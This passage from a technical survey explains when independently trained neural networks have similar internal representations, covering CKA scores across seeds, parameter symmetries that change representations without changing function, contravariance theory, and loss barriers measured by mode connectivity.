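The networks can therefore differ in most of the 64 directions and still have a high CKA, because those directions carry little variance. This also helps explain the early findings, since Wang and colleagues' method required whole units to match closely, including their weak components, which CKA mostly ignores.

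Because there were ten shared dimensions and ten classes, Kornblith and colleagues checked whether the networks represented images similarly beyond separating them by class. They computed CKA separately within each class, using a wider 10-layer design, and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so those networks also arranged different pictures of, say, a horse in similar ways.

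### Where seeds agree less

Wider networks trained from different seeds are more alike. When Kornblith and colleagues varied the number of channels per layer, CKA between seeds approached 1 as the width increased, and early layers levelled off at fewer channels than later ones. Sampling bias also raises the scores of wide layers, but it is unlikely to explain this result because they used 10,000 test images. With that many images, unrelated layers would score only about 0.03 even if their activations effectively spanned 300 directions.

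A moderate score is therefore less surprising in a narrow network or a late layer. Late layers also differ more when something other than the seed changes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a comparable collection with 100 classes, but their later layers differed. Networks with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, differed most at the last convolutional layer.

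*TextTeacher* (2026) also found that early layers were similar across three seeds of a small vision transformer, while deeper ones varied substantially. Adding a language-based training objective made the deeper layers more consistent. Early layers also settle sooner during training, according to earlier work that *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reviews. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to observe this in image classifiers, and a later study found the same in the Pythia language models using CKA.

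Architecture can affect how similar two networks' representations are more than training does. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from each step to the next. For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 configurations. When compared by similarity score, the networks fell into groups by architecture and activation function. Most of the results used SVCCA, but CKA gave similar groupings. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more alike than two trained networks of different types.

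The networks nevertheless solved the tasks in much the same way. In one task, a network had to remember the latest value, −1 or 1, on each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable states, one for each combination of values, and unstable states between them that steered it from one stable state to another. For each network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph of which states led to which, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. They discarded the networks with an unusual number of states, under 10% of the total, so the agreement looks slightly better than it was. Even so, networks with different architectures can have a low similarity score and still solve a task in much the same way.

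### The claim that large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the representations of increasingly capable models converge even when the models differ in design, training data and type of input, not just random seed. Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, the neighbour overlap whose upward trend remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), it is still an open problem in what sense differently trained large models learn similar representations, and which measure should be used to decide.

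### Language models trained from several seeds

Recent measurements on transformers show how much ordinary scores vary. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2-small, a 12-block language model, using five seeds for each of five collections of text. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained much smaller transformers from 30 seeds on a Python-like artificial language and compared all 435 pairs. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained small transformers on geometric tasks about cities, with three seeds for each combination of tasks.

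In the table, attention layers are the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately.

| Networks | Part compared | Linear CKA between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, English stories (Parra) | Last eight blocks | 0.90 |
| GPT-2-small, machine code | Last eight blocks | 0.86 |
| GPT-2-small, C | Last eight blocks | 0.81 |
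| GPT-2-small, Python | Last eight blocks | 0.71 |
| GPT-2-small, assembly code | Last eight blocks | 0.69 |
| GPT-2-small, untrained | Last eight blocks | 0.67 |
| Two-layer transformers, artificial language (Schulz and colleagues) | Attention / MLP | 0.25–0.26 / 0.54 |
| Four-layer transformers, artificial language | Attention / MLP | 0.25 / 0.47 |
| Small transformers, two city tasks (*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*) | Layer 5 | At least 0.89 |

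A score of 0.6 would be low for two GPT-2 models trained on stories but very high for the attention layers of Schulz and colleagues' models. No single cut-off can therefore identify an unusually low score. Each score has to be compared with those of other pairs that have the same design and training data, measured at the same layer on the same inputs.

The training task also affects the baseline. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, agreement between seeds was less consistent for networks trained on one task than on two. Training data can affect similarity more than the seed does. In the later blocks of Parra's models, similarity was 0.39 lower between English and code models than among English models, and average similarity between Python and C models was 0.50.

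Parra's figures need careful reading because they come from 243 English sentences and layers of 768 units. The untrained models' activations effectively used 62 to 83 directions, so by Shi and colleagues' formula, standard CKA would average 0.26 to 0.34 even if the sentences were shuffled. For the models trained on stories, which effectively used about 26 directions, it would average about 0.11. Sampling bias therefore probably makes training look less important than it is. The untrained score also comes from a single pair of networks. The code models were compared on English sentences, which are very different from most of their training data. The models trained on machine code effectively used only about three directions, so their score of 0.86 reflects similarity in only those few directions.

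Training raises similarity scores much more in some settings than in others. Parra's untrained models scored almost as high as those trained on assembly code, but training encoders without labels raised alignment by a factor of 30 to 100 in *The Platonic Defense* (2026). Researchers therefore have to measure the untrained baseline for their own networks and inputs.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between all the layers of a single language model, repeated this for three seeds, and found that the resulting tables had correlations above 0.99. The pattern of similarities among a model's own layers was therefore stable across seeds. But two networks can share that pattern without representing any input alike, so these correlations don't measure the CKA between seeds.

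McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes the much stronger claim that networks with different seeds compute the same function and differ internally by a rotation. If that were the only difference, CKA would be 1. McCann took nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70m and trained a sparse autoencoder on one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In most layers of the other versions, this autoencoder did worse than predicting the average activation. After a single rotation of each layer's activations, it recovered 85% to 99% of their variance.

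That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. In a smaller model, McCann found that a similar autoencoder could rebuild 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require the two networks to arrange the same inputs in the same way. A better test is whether each dictionary entry becomes active on the same text in both networks. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. The networks have a good deal in common once rotated, but the rotation doesn't account for all their differences.

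### Thin evidence on the optimiser

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, might produce larger differences than changing the seed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that optimisers affect what kind of solution training finds as well as how quickly it finds one. However, there is little direct evidence from CKA comparisons of networks trained independently with different optimisers.

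The available results are indirect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers on several related versions of a task. SGD appeared to learn a representation that the versions shared, while Adam and Muon, two popular alternatives, did not. SGD seemed to lose this advantage with a different loss function. *Frankenstein Optimizer* (2025), which promotes its own optimiser, used CKA and found that fine-tuning (further training of a trained network) with Adam or a related method, RMSProp, moved representations further from their starting point. But those networks began from pretrained weights, so the result is only weak evidence about independent runs. The survey of representation potentials mentions a study by Sharon and Dar in which similarity went through distinct phases during training, which were clearer with SGD.

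### Seeds with similar losses and different abilities

Larger language models trained from different seeds also produce more similar outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differed between seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. This reconvergence was faster in larger models. Predictions were most similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the". The effect of model size fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding on width, although networks can produce similar outputs without having similar internal representations.

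The random seed can affect what a network is able to learn next, even when the training loss is nearly the same. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data consisted of statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never included their coordinates. The final losses all fell within a 5% band, but plots of the networks' representations of the cities looked different.

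Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and differences in the original loss accounted for only 17% of the variation.

To find out whether the representations were responsible, Yang and Park trained two of the weak networks to imitate a strong network's activations at layer 5. This raised their test accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a weak network to imitate the strong network's outputs instead left its accuracy at about 0.07. The unlucky seeds had therefore left the weak networks with worse representations for the new task, although their original training loss barely showed it. This is a different problem from getting stuck at a high training loss.

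## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

A network's hidden layer can change drastically without changing the function the network computes, provided that the weights after that layer change to match. If two training runs differ only in this way, they reached the same solution, encoded differently, and the second step of the inference fails.

### Perfect solutions of a linear network

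Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom there is in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. For an input x, the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. The loss is the mean squared error. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output, every local minimum is a global one, and the minima are exactly the weights that satisfy

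$$W_2 W_1 \Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx}$$

where Σxx holds the average products between pairs of inputs to the network, and Σyx the average products between correct outputs and inputs.

This condition constrains only the product W₂W₁, so the next layer can again compensate for any invertible map Q of the hidden layer. If W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹, every output stays the same. But the representation H becomes HQᵀ, so its Gram matrix HHᵀ becomes HQᵀQHᵀ, which is usually different unless Q is a rotation or reflection.

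Q can also change gradually, because a continuous path of invertible matrices connects the identity to any Q with a positive determinant. Every matrix on the path gives a network with the same loss. If the determinant is negative, reflecting the hidden layer makes it positive without changing CKA.

Braun and colleagues simulated random walks through the set of perfect solutions to a task. At each of 100 steps, they nudged both weight matrices at random, then used gradient descent to bring the weights back to a perfect solution. Still, when they compared the distances between inputs in networks on separate walks, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably, and a linear readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working. On another task, which placed 16 items in a hierarchy of categories, they found a perfect solution whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant.

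Conversely, changing only W₂ alters the outputs but not the hidden representation, so a CKA of 1 between the hidden layers of two networks doesn't show that they compute the same function.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other does, regardless of the readout. Two representations with the same information about the input are therefore functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input, but representations can be functionally similar for a task without having the same information about the input. Similarity on a detailed task also implies similarity on any coarser version of it. If two networks encode the same information about an animal's breed, they encode the same information about whether it is a cat or a dog.

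### A path of constant loss

The networks that code the animal and the time of day at strengths of 10 and 1 lie at the two ends of such a path. Suppose a network receives one input for the animal and one for the time, each either 1 or −1, and must report both. Each hidden unit multiplies one input by an incoming weight s, and the readout multiplies the result by 1/s.

The animal unit starts with strength 10 and the time unit with strength 1. We can reduce the animal unit's strength to 1 and increase the time unit's to 10, then adjust the readout weights so that the network still computes the same function.

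| Animal strength | Time strength | Loss | CKA with the start | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 102.0 |
| 5.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.996 | 35.1 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 20.2 |
| 1.8 | 5.6 | 0 | 0.11 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 102.0 |

CKA falls from 1 to 0.02 along the path while the loss stays at zero, so a low CKA score does not by itself imply a loss barrier, but the path has to curve. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, each incoming weight is 5.5 and each readout weight is 0.55. Their product is about 3 instead of 1, so both outputs are about three times too large.

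### Solutions with a unique representation

The last column of the table matters once training includes weight decay, the penalty on large weights that appeared as the last term of the training loss. A unit with incoming weight s and readout weight 1/s costs s² + 1/s², which is 100.01 at s = 10 and 2 at s = 1. Weight decay therefore draws both networks towards strengths of 1 and 1, where their total cost is 4 and the CKA between them is 1. (It also shrinks the outputs slightly, but by the same amount for both units.)

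The balanced strengths depend on the task. If the outputs had to be ±4 for the animal and ±1 for the time, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights would have hidden strengths of 2 and 1, like network A in the original example, and its sum would be 10. Network B, with strengths of 1 and 2, could solve the same task, but its sum would be 21.25.

Braun and colleagues divide the perfect solutions of linear networks into four classes, some of which contain others. The size of a matrix here means the sum of its squared entries.

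| Class | Quantity minimised among perfect solutions | Unique Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

The least-squares rule doesn't constrain Q because it depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every Q. In the first two classes, the hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out. The last two rules penalise each layer separately, so irrelevant information and imbalance between the layers both increase the penalty without improving the fit. The hidden layer's responses to the training inputs can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their Gram matrix is unique.

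In a solution with minimum representation norm, the hidden layer's Gram matrix is the matrix square root of the outputs' Gram matrix, so it depends only on how the task relates the inputs to one another. In a solution with minimum weight norm, it also depends on how the inputs themselves are arranged. The hidden-layer Gram matrices of the two solutions are proportional when the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, two networks can compute the same function, each with the unique representation for the norm it minimises, and still have a CKA below 1.

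### How training might select a representation

Braun and colleagues' classification doesn't assume any particular learning algorithm, so it leaves open which solutions are reachable. For the animal-and-time network, the starting weights largely decide this when there is no weight decay. Let a unit have incoming weight s and readout weight r. The loss L depends only on their product, p = sr, so gradient descent with very small steps gives

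$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -L'(p)\,r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -L'(p)\,s, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(s^2 - r^2) = 0$$

A unit that starts with s = 10 and r = 0 keeps s² − r² at 100 and ends with a strength of about 10. A unit that starts with s = 0.1 and r = 0.05 ends with a strength of about 1.002. Networks with small starting weights therefore end up nearly balanced whatever the seed, while large starting weights can leave a lasting imbalance. Weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially.

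Noise can have a similar effect only if it is in the weights. Noise in the inputs raises the expected loss in proportion to the size of the overall map W₂W₁, which doesn't depend on Q. Performance on new examples also depends only on this map. Braun and colleagues conclude that a linear network can be robust to noisy inputs and generalise well without having a representation that reflects the task.

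Suppose instead that small independent errors with variance σ² affect a unit's two weights. An error in the readout weight has its effect multiplied by s, and an error in the incoming weight has its effect multiplied by 1/s. The expected squared error in the output is

$$\sigma^2\left(s^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}\right) + \sigma^4$$

With σ = 0.01, this is about 0.01 for a unit of strength 10 and 0.0002 for a unit of strength 1. For two-layer linear networks in general, Braun and colleagues prove that the perfect solutions least sensitive to weight noise are those with minimum representation norm. They assume that the noise is independent, with mean zero and suitably scaled variances in the two layers. The theorem identifies the most robust solutions, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

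Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, offer a mechanism for SGD. Their networks are stacks of trainable linear layers between fixed invertible matrices. Following earlier work, they approximate SGD with step size η as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta \ell\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The second term favours solutions at which single examples pull less strongly on the weights. In the animal-and-time network with equally noisy labels for both outputs, it is again proportional to the total of s² + 1/s² over the two units.

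Almost all minima of the ordinary loss have unaligned representations. But when η is very small, every global minimum of the modified loss gives the same representation up to rotation and scale. This holds even for networks of different widths and depths, and for networks that receive the same data through different invertible linear maps. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory (2025)* reports an experiment consistent with this result, in which two deep linear networks, trained separately on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits, became aligned at every pair of layers.

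The proof requires label noise that is independent of the input. Without noise, every example's gradient would be zero at a perfect fit, so the extra term would also be zero and would not favour one perfect fit over another. The conclusion is also too strong for real networks. If every layer had the same representation, Kornblith and colleagues could not have used CKA to match layers by depth.

Some forms of selection also conflict with each other. Ziyin and Chuang point out that weight decay balances the sizes of weights in neighbouring layers, while the gradient term balances the sizes of their gradients, and improving one balance often worsens the other. Two runs with different amounts of weight decay could therefore end with different representations of the same function.

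### Adding, duplicating and scaling units

The path from strength 10 to strength 1 also works for ReLU units, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. Theiss and colleagues study nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and show that the parameter symmetries they catalogue change the representation in just three ways:

- **Adding features.** A new unit with a readout weight of zero changes the hidden layer but not the output. A group of units whose contributions cancel does the same.
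- **Duplicating features.** Two copies of a unit can share its readout weight between them.
- **Scaling features.** A unit's activation can grow or shrink while its readout weight compensates.

A feature here is one unit's activations over all the inputs. The Gram matrix is a sum with one term per feature, and these changes either add terms or change the weights of existing ones. In a ReLU network, scaling can give the existing terms any positive weights.

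The XOR difference network from the first section produces exactly the same output if we add the sum network's two hidden units to it with readout weights of zero. Doubling the new units' incoming weights doesn't change the output either, but the enlarged network then has a CKA of only 0.15 with the original difference network and 0.99 with the sum network, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues built a similar example by adding one feature to a trained XOR solution, duplicating it and rescaling the copies.

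The trained networks differed in function as well as representation. Of 1,000 runs, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹², and these fell into six groups of 25 to 88 networks. The groups form the two families mentioned earlier, whose outputs vary along different diagonals of the input plane. Here a low similarity score accompanies a different solution, but the constructed example shows that the score alone could not establish that the solutions differ.

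Choosing the network with the smallest total squared weight removes much of the ambiguity. This eliminates added units that don't contribute to the output and gives each remaining feature a weight set by its contribution to the function. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting Gram matrix is unique and doesn't depend on the network's width. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions, but each has its own Gram matrix. This is because the selection compares only networks that compute the same function, so it doesn't turn the sum network into the difference network.

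Braun and colleagues found comparable freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. In a separate test, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones without changing the function at all. With noise in the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

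### Almost the same function

Trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, and small differences in their outputs allow further differences in representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each label by the inner product of an input vector and a label vector. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map converts one model's input vectors into the other's.

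Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' representations need not be linearly related when their probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct two models that place the labels in a different order around the space, so labels that are neighbours in one are far apart in the other. In both, each input is close to its correct label. As the label vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the correct answer, and the difference between their probabilities tends to zero. The input vectors don't change, and no linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

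Two classifiers can therefore both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have clearly different representations. CKA between them would also be below 1, since a score of 1 requires the representations to match up to rotation and scaling, which is a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The functions in such cases differ, mainly in which wrong answers get the highest probability, but this barely affects the training loss.

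### Why wider networks can still agree more

Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores compatible with one function grows with the width of a ReLU network, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. Their similarity score is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two uncentred Gram matrices, so it can be negative. If none of the test inputs is a weighted average of the others (with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative), a wide enough network can compute the function while its correlation with any reference comes arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 test inputs, 4,949 more units than the function needs are enough.

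Kornblith and colleagues found that independently trained networks become more alike as they get wider. This need not contradict the theorem, which describes solutions that exist whether or not training reaches them. Extra width makes room for idle and duplicated units with arbitrary strengths, but training may never produce most of these arrangements. If training favours small weights, it could lead networks of any width towards the same Gram matrix.

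Initialisation may also help make wide networks more similar. Very wide layers with random weights have nearly the same Gram matrix, so wide networks begin training more alike than narrow ones. Wider networks may also learn more similar functions. In synthetic experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar output probabilities as well as more similar representations.

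If selection for small weights is responsible, wide networks that start with large, unbalanced weights and train without weight decay should have less similar representations, even when their outputs match. If convergence of the functions is responsible, the change in starting weights should matter much less.

### The argument from hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the strongest theoretical case for expecting similar representations. They build on the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task should be more alike.

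Two layers are weakly aligned if an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one into the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units in one match individual units in the other, apart from scale. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and its output affects the next layer.

Their first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every used unit in the earlier layer of one network has a matching unit in the other. This is because a ReLU unit puts a kink in the next layer's activations at its threshold, and a linear map can neither remove nor move that kink. If a layer has 512 units and solving the task takes at least 384 of them, at least 75% of the layer's units must match.

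A second theorem states that if two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at a late layer, the earlier layers it covers must be strongly aligned. The networks must be minimal, with no redundant units in those layers, and their weights must lie outside an exceptional set that has zero volume in the space of all weights. An approximate version limits how much errors can grow from layer to layer. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are close enough to minimal, and whether training might move weights towards the exceptional set.

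When a task is very easy, networks that solve it with as few units as possible can still have different representations. The difference network and the sum network both solve XOR with two hidden units, but no invertible map matches their hidden layers, because each gives the same activations to inputs that the other distinguishes. XOR fixes the output at only four isolated points, which is too few to determine where each unit's threshold lies.

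Yamins and Nayebi cite evidence from trained networks, drawn from work by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers with different seeds. Linear maps between these networks matched them well just before each nonlinearity, much less well just after it, and better again before the next one. This fits the idea that networks share useful information at each stage, but it doesn't show that the networks are minimal.

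Theiss and colleagues argue that the contravariance principle cannot by itself explain similar representations in networks with spare capacity, because the number of possible implementations need not shrink if researchers use larger networks for harder tasks. Yamins and Nayebi counter that having many weights doesn't mean that most units are redundant. Larger language models keep achieving lower loss when data and computation grow too, which suggests that they use the additional units. The disagreement is about what share of a layer's units a task requires. Yamins and Nayebi expect this share to be moderate or high, and suggest measuring it by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

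Even if they are right, their theorems don't guarantee a high CKA score. They construct two networks that compute the same function with the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M copies of the second. Linear CKA between them is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.02 for M = 100, the same as in the animal-and-time example. They write that "low raw CKA by itself proves little".

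### Correcting for the choice of encoding

Yamins and Nayebi propose removing this ambiguity before computing CKA. Their simplest method merges duplicated units, drops redundant ones, and scales each remaining unit's activations to the same overall size, so that every distinct feature counts equally. This correction raises the CKA between the two animal-and-time networks from 0.02 to 1. The corrected CKA between the original difference network and the version with two idle units is also 1.

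Equal weighting counts a feature that barely affects the output as much as one that dominates it. Yamins and Nayebi also describe a version that uses the minimum-norm weights, which keeps information about each feature's importance but depends on the choice of norm. Neither version removes every difference in encoding from a deep network, so if the score stays low, the networks' outputs on new inputs still need to be compared. For the difference and sum networks, which do compute different functions, equal weighting raises CKA only from 0.04 to 0.11.

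## Low similarity and loss barriers between trained networks

Two training runs can find different solutions with no loss barrier between them. To check the third step of the inference, researchers therefore have to measure both how similar two networks are and how far the loss must rise along a path between them. Yang and colleagues did this for thousands of networks in 2021, and later studies have extended or complicated their results.

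### Mode connectivity and the search for a path

A mode is a trained network with low loss. For two modes with weights θ and θ′, mode connectivity is

$$\mathrm{mc}(\theta,\theta') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}(\theta')\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\gamma(t^*)\big)$$

Here γ is a path through weight space from θ at t = 0 to θ′ at t = 1, and t* is the value of t where the loss on the path differs most, in either direction, from the average of the losses at the two ends.

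A negative value means the loss rises along the path, and it equals the loss barrier from the first section with its sign reversed. On the straight line between the XOR difference network and its swapped copy, the loss climbs from 0 to 0.5, so the connectivity of that line is −0.5. A value near zero means the loss along the path stays close to the loss at its ends. A positive value means the loss falls below that of both networks somewhere along the path, so training stopped short of a good minimum.

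In most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues used the percentage of training examples a network gets wrong in place of the loss. If two networks each get 20% wrong and the network at the worst point on the path gets 60% wrong, the connectivity is −40. If the error instead falls to 5% along the path, the connectivity is +15.

They looked for curved paths, using a method that Garipov and colleagues published in 2018. The path is a Bézier curve with one adjustable point φ, which is itself a full set of weights:

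$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta + 2t(1-t)\,\varphi + t^2\,\theta'$$

The search keeps the two trained networks fixed. At each step, it picks a random t and updates φ by gradient descent to lower the loss at γ(t). Repeating this lowers the average loss along the curve. Yang and colleagues ran the search for 50 passes through the training data and then checked five points on each curve.

In the animal-and-time networks, the squared error reaches 4.1 per output on the straight line between strengths (10, 1) and (1, 10). If the curve's one adjustable point, φ, gives both hidden units an incoming weight of 0.825 and a readout weight of 0.0825, the curve passes through the balanced network halfway along. The outputs along the curve are then never more than 14% too small, so the squared error stays below 0.02. The remaining error is due to the curve's limited shape, because a path with zero loss exists.

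Connectivity can therefore be slightly negative because the search missed a low-loss path that exists. Counting wrong answers can also hide a rise in loss. If outputs were scored only by their sign, even the networks on the straight line between these two networks would make no errors.

### Varying the load and the temperature

Yang and colleagues organised their experiments around two quantities named after terms in statistical physics, load and temperature. Load is the amount and difficulty of the data relative to the size of the network. Narrowing the network, adding training examples or corrupting some labels raises it. Temperature is the amount of noise in training. Smaller batches raise it because they give rougher estimates of the slope of the loss. Cutting the batch from 128 examples to 32 roughly doubles the random error in the estimate. A larger step size or stronger weight decay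 also counts as a higher temperature.

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes, with five runs at each setting. They measured training loss, test accuracy, mode connectivity, CKA and sharpness for every setting.

Sharpness is how steeply the loss curves upwards around a solution. It is usually measured from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace gives the total over all directions. For a single weight, the losses (w − 3)² and 100(w − 3)² have the same minimum, but their second derivatives are 2 and 200.

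Like CKA, sharpness depends on how a network encodes its function. For one unit of the animal-and-time network, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect solution is 2(s² + 1/s²), where s is the unit's strength. The trace is 4 when s = 1 and about 200 when s = 10, although the function is the same. Connectivity and output similarity were meant to capture what a local measure like sharpness leaves out.

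### Four phases, one of them split by CKA

The results fell into four regions of the grid, which Yang and colleagues call phases. They used CKA to divide the fourth phase in two, although the change between the two parts was gradual. The table describes the main experiment.

| Phase | Typical setting | Training loss | Minimum | Mode connectivity | CKA between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Narrow, noisy training | High | Sharp | Negative | Lowest |
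| II | Wide, noisy training | High | Sharp | Positive | Lowest |
| III | Narrow, little noise | Low | Flat | Negative | Intermediate |
| IV-A | Wide, little noise | Low | Flat | Near zero | Higher |
| IV-B | Wider still, or moderate noise | Low | Flat | Near zero | Highest |

Test accuracy was best in Phase IV-B, where networks were connected and similar and sat in flat minima. Sharpness alone would not have been enough to identify this phase. The narrow networks of Phase III sat in minima about as flat as those of Phase IV-A but had lower test accuracy. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on photographs of house numbers and with VGG-11, another image architecture.

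Phase III most closely matches the account in which runs get stuck at separate solutions. Its networks have loss barriers between them, and their CKA is lower than in Phase IV. With 10% of the training labels randomised, CKA in Phase III fell below that of the noisier phases at some widths. At those widths, noisy training that never fitted the data closely gave the best test accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse results of training with little noise throughout to insufficient exploration, because SGD settles before it has found a better minimum.

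Some evidence supports them. Starting with a large step size and reducing it later improved accuracy the most near the boundary between poorly and well-connected networks, where early exploration might be expected to help. But there is another explanation for the result with wrong labels. A network that reaches almost zero training loss on those labels has memorised them, and noise may have helped just by preventing that. Stopping training early also improved results considerably in a translation experiment, where connectivity stayed negative at every width tested.

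Whichever explanation is right, these barriers did not keep the training loss high. Phase III networks reached almost zero loss on the partly mislabelled data but had poor accuracy on new images. Training loss was high in Phase I, but larger batches at the same width were enough to lower it while the connectivity stayed negative, so noise explains the high loss better than barriers do.

### Dissimilar networks without a barrier

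Yang and colleagues observed settings that produced dissimilar networks with good connectivity, but none that produced similar networks with poor connectivity. In their experiments, a loss barrier was therefore a reliable sign that networks were dissimilar, but a barrier could not be reliably inferred from dissimilarity.

Trained networks can be dissimilar without a loss barrier between them, as in Phase IV-A. Adding random noise to the pixels of the training images also produced this pattern. As the noise increased, CKA between runs fell, but mode connectivity stayed close to zero, meaning there was little or no barrier. Yang and colleagues recommend getting more high-quality data when networks are dissimilar but flat and well connected. On their reading, the runs disagree because the data contain too little information about the right answer.

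Connectivity and CKA diverge even more clearly when the amount of data varies. With up to ten times as many training images, test accuracy and CKA both rose while connectivity got worse. If barriers were the main cause of dissimilarity, worse connectivity should have come with lower CKA. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra width makes the loss landscape better connected, while extra data makes the solutions more similar.

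This result also makes it harder to interpret the association between connectivity, similarity and accuracy as causal. Each experiment changed the width, the data or the training noise, and any of these could affect all three. Nobody removed a barrier while holding everything else fixed and then checked whether the networks became more similar.

The missing combination, similar networks separated by a loss barrier, may also be possible. It already occurs when the path must be straight, as with the difference network and its swapped copy. Since more data raised CKA and worsened connectivity, enough data might produce similar networks that even a search over curved paths could not connect.

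### What these CKA scores compare

Yang and colleagues computed CKA on the networks' final outputs, after the softmax function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, rather than on hidden layers. As inputs they used 640 blends, each mixing two training images in nearly equal parts. They did not use the original training images because networks that fit those images perfectly give nearly the same outputs on them.

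Sampling bias is not a concern with these scores. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in at most nine directions, so shuffling 640 inputs would give an average CKA of no more than 9/639, or about 0.014.

The choice of inputs matters more. A blend of a cat and a lorry has no correct label. One network may classify it as a cat with near certainty and another as a lorry, even though both classify every training image correctly. A low score may therefore partly reflect differences in how networks classify ambiguous images that would never occur in use. Yang and colleagues tried different blending proportions and got similar results. They also tried ordinary training images with pixel noise, and found that CKA was less informative when the noise was small, especially for networks with almost zero training loss.

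A low CKA between outputs, unlike one between hidden layers, shows that the networks compute different functions on the inputs used. The second step of the inference therefore held for the well-connected, dissimilar networks, at least on blended images, but the third still failed.

Using hidden-layer scores would probably further weaken the link between dissimilarity and loss barriers. Pairs like the animal-and-time networks would count as similar in Yang and colleagues' measurements but as dissimilar in most other studies that use CKA.

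### When the search fails

A search can easily miss a low-loss path because it has to adjust millions of weights, and because the curve with the lowest average loss may not have the lowest peak.

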